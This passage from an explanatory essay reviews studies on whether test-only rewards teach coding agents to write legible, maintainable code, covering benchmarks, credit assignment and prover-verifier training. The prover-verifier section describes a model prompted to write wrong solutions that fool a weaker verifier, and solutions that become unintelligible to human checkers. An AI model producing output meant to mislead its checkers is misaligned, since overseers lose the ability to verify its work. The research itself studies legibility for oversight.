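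But it gave the model little reason to write a legible first draft. The trained models made larger changes between attempts, whereas the untrained ones often submitted the same program again. The more of a program a model replaces, the less it matters whether the old version was readable. In early experiments, the models also sometimes wrote invalid code in attempts before the last one, so Gehring and colleagues added a penalty of 0.2. Evidently a reward for eventual success doesn't always keep early drafts valid. Gehring and colleagues did not measure code quality.

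The model could also see the problem, its earlier programs and the test results while it worked on a repair. A programmer who returns to a file after a year has only the code and its documentation, so clear names and comments matter much more. A model is in a similar position only if it returns to its code in a new session.

Training on real software issues rarely requires a model to maintain code it wrote earlier. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, tests are the most faithful reward for this kind of work, and several leading systems rely mainly on them. An agent may run and debug its changes many times before it finishes an issue, but once it has finished, it faces no penalty for a cluttered fix that passes the tests.

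### Does cleaner code help an agent change it?

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents benefit from clean code. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes the code analyzer SonarQube. They built six pairs of repositories that behave the same, but one repository in each pair has far more SonarQube issues. For three pairs, AI agents made a clean repository messier by duplicating logic, adding dead code and merging helper functions into the code that called them. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository.

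Claude Code, an agent running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. The cleaner code therefore didn't make the agent more successful, although scores this high left little room for improvement.

The agent did less work on the cleaner versions, reading 7.1% fewer tokens, writing 8.5% fewer, and returning to files it had already edited 34% less often. The savings varied widely, and on 11 of the 27 main tasks the agent read more tokens on the cleaner version. Effort affects a test-only reward only if the agent reaches a limit on time or tokens, so a 7% saving would change the result of few attempts. If the trainer also penalized token use, clean code would have a larger advantage.

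Two other studies compared code by agents with code by people. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of certain functions from real projects and had an agent write new ones. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests. An agent then worked on an issue involving that code, starting from either the agent's version or the human original.

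Agents did worse with the agent's code than with the human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Averaged over the tasks that all four models attempted, the drop was about 5.5 points. Across all results, agents succeeded only with the human code in about 292 cases and only with the agent's code in 162.

Changes to input checking and error handling predicted which version would work better, but standard measures of the starting code's complexity and length did not. When the agent's version had changed how the code handled bad input or errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. In some cases, the human code raised an error where the agent's code silently used a default value. The defensive search function hides errors in a similar way.

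So training that made models build on their own code might discourage at least this habit. But the regression explained only a small part of the difference, and a language model that examined the failures traced just 20.6% of them to such changes. The later tests also came from the original projects, so an agent's code could be readable and still fail them because it raised a different kind of error from the one the project expected.

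Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary maintenance in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with their own. Each attempt began in a new session, so only the code carried over.

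Across 1,996 such pairs, agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. But most of the loss came from bugs. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed tests for the earlier changes. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and the failures also made the new task harder.

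When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents starting from that code completed the new task and kept all earlier tests passing 2.7 percentage points more often than agents starting from the developers' code (95% confidence interval: −0.5 to +6.1). On the new task alone, they succeeded 1.1 points less often (−3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage is still possible. None of six measured properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity, clearly predicted when it would do worse starting from its own code.

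Agents may have written too little code in these sequences to create a mess. The developers' version of a typical change was only 17 lines long, and an agent inherited at most two of its own changes. In Patel and colleagues' study, the later issue directly involved functions the agent had written, which may be why they found a harmful effect even though the code passed its existing tests.

Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that a reward for long-term success would mostly teach a model to get early changes right, and would favor this much more strongly than making them readable, because a bug in an early change leads to later failures. If messy code were more likely to be correct at first, that advantage would count several times.

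These experiments don't support a repair advantage as large as the example's 20 points. But none of them compared how often an agent repairs its own failing code when that code is clean and when it is messy, so they don't rule out the 6-point advantage that clean code needs to break even.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to code quality over longer sequences of changes. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and three more languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it later. At each stage, the agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but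 not the tests or its earlier conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than 10 independent paths, where a function's complexity is its number of paths times the square root of its number of lines. For example, if a program has one function with 4 paths and 9 lines and another with 16 paths and 100 lines, their complexities are 12 and 160, and erosion is 160/172, or 93%.

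Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. It handled seven command-line options with nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the repeated logic into a helper function. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages.

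In the histories of 473 human-maintained repositories, erosion rose 53% of the time, and both measures grew several times more slowly per step than in the benchmark. But the steps aren't equivalent, because each stage of the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a very young program, while many of the repositories were mature projects.

The researchers also tried a prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid. It made the code much cleaner, but the cleaner code was no easier for the agents to extend successfully:

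| Model | Erosion, ordinary prompt → quality prompt | Stages where all tests passed | Stages where all tests of the new requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 26.0% → 23.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 23.5% → 25.5% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 28.1% → 24.0% |

With 196 stages, differences of this size could be due to chance. The prompt may also have distracted the models from correctness, hiding some benefit of the cleaner code. Still, if legible code made a large difference to later success, cutting erosion by a third or more should have produced some visible gain. In most cases, the code started out better but kept deteriorating at about the same rate.

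The benchmark tests the habits that models already have. The models had to work on their own code, but nobody updated their weights between stages, so a model that struggled at stage five because of a poor design at stage one had no chance to learn from it. The decline in their code therefore doesn't refute the 2025 prediction, which is about what models would learn if later success affected their training.

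The results do suggest that today's training hasn't taught models to maintain their own code well, even when it includes some reward for style. Cursor used such rewards to train Composer 2, but the model's code had an average erosion of 0.72 and verbosity of 0.45, close to the averages of 0.68 and 0.44 for all the agents' code.

### Credit for an early choice of style

Even if legible code helps later, training will favor it only if the algorithm credits the earlier choice for the later success. Gehring and colleagues' setup does this because the reward comes at the end and isn't discounted, so a successful repair raises the probability of the first attempt as well as the second. In the repair example, the model succeeds on 70% of problems when its first attempt is clean and 61.5% when it is messy, so training would favor clean first attempts.

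A small change to the reward can remove this effect. *Satori-SWE* (2025) describes a method for training a model to improve a software patch over several rounds. Rewarding only the final patch gives the model little guidance, so the method rewards each round for how much it improves on the previous patch. Over a complete run, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a first patch that was easy to improve would still get credit for later improvements.

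But generating complete runs takes a lot of compute, so the method trains each round separately. A patch then gets no reward for being easy to repair in the next round. With the numbers in the repair example, clean first attempts would earn an average reward of 0.40 and messy ones 0.45, so training would favor messy first attempts even though clean ones succeed more often in the end.

Longer tasks also make the advantage of clean code harder to detect. Suppose a program has ten parts, the model writes each one in either a clean or a messy style, and the program passes only if all ten work. Each part works 70% of the time if it is clean and 61.5% if it is messy. A program with ten clean parts passes 2.8% of the time, and one with nine clean parts and one messy part passes 2.5% of the time. Writing that last part cleanly raises the pass rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, compared with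 8.5 in a one-part program. To make the gap twice as large as its standard error, a trainer would need about 17,500 attempts of each kind, compared with about 250 for the one-part program.

If the model chose one style for the whole program, the difference would be much easier to detect. Trainers can also reward each part that works. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report on practical experience with rewards for coding agents, treats the general problem as unsolved. When an agent builds a whole repository, the result depends on many earlier decisions, and trainers need better ways to work out how much each one contributed.

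No published training run seems to have both rewarded a model for success over successive changes to its own code and measured the quality of that code. Researchers could do such a run with problems like those in SlopCodeBench. One group of models would build on its own code from stage to stage, and the reward for each stage would include part of the rewards from later stages. A control group would start every stage from a fixed reference solution and be rewarded only for that stage. Both groups would get the same requirements and tests. If maintaining their own code teaches models to write legibly, the first group should learn to write less eroded and less verbose code than the control group, even when both write a program from scratch.

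### Legible to models and legible to people

Such an experiment could succeed by its own measures and still produce code that people find hard to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to reach correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its solutions became longer, often solved the same question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answers were right. Contractors with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

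The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. At other times, they told it to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and used these to make the verifier harder to fool in later rounds. By the end, people could check the larger model's honest solutions about as well as they could before training. The larger model was also more accurate than before, though less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers.

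Training worked when the verifier was pretrained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computation used to pretrain the model writing the solutions. When the two models were the same size, the solutions became accurate but were hard for people to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

When a model debugs its own code, the reader is as capable as the writer. If the result carries over, this training would put little pressure on the model to write code that a less capable reader could follow. The comparison is loose, because checking a solution that may be meant to fool you is different from looking for a bug. But it suggests a simple variation on training with repair, in which a smaller model has to fix or extend the larger one's code. The larger model would then get more reward for code that a weaker reader can work with.

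More recent studies suggest that some of the same features of code help both models and people. Descriptive names are the clearest example. Without them, models in *When Names Disappear* often did worse at summarizing code organized into classes. Simoes and Venson (2025), cited by Trivedi and Schmitt, had nine models rate the readability of twelve Java classes. Changing the names affected the ratings most, removing comments mattered less, and fixing the issues that SonarQube had flagged made almost no difference.

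Structure seems to help agents mainly by letting them find things. In one of Trivedi and Schmitt's tasks, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines each, and the clean version split each into about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the right helper by name, and it read 35% fewer tokens. But across the 13 tasks with very complex functions or classes, cleaner code saved no input tokens on average, because the agent had to open more files. A person might still prefer the smaller functions, since people can't take in several hundred lines at once as easily as a model can.

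Very little of the newer evidence concerns people who maintain an agent's code. Patel and colleagues did not study them because that would have required many developers. Kadam cites one indirect result, a study of GitHub projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development sped up considerably but temporarily, while code complexity and static analysis warnings rose and stayed higher. This is consistent with cluttered code slowing later work, although the speedup could have faded for other reasons.

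The 2025 prediction allowed that the code that suits AI agents could diverge from the code that suits people, with a period of clean code followed by patterns that suit groups of agents. If agents do most of the maintenance during training, test-only rewards may favor names and structures that are easy to search for, which also help people. Those rewards would do much less to encourage short functions or explanations of the model's decisions, because an agent can often work without them.
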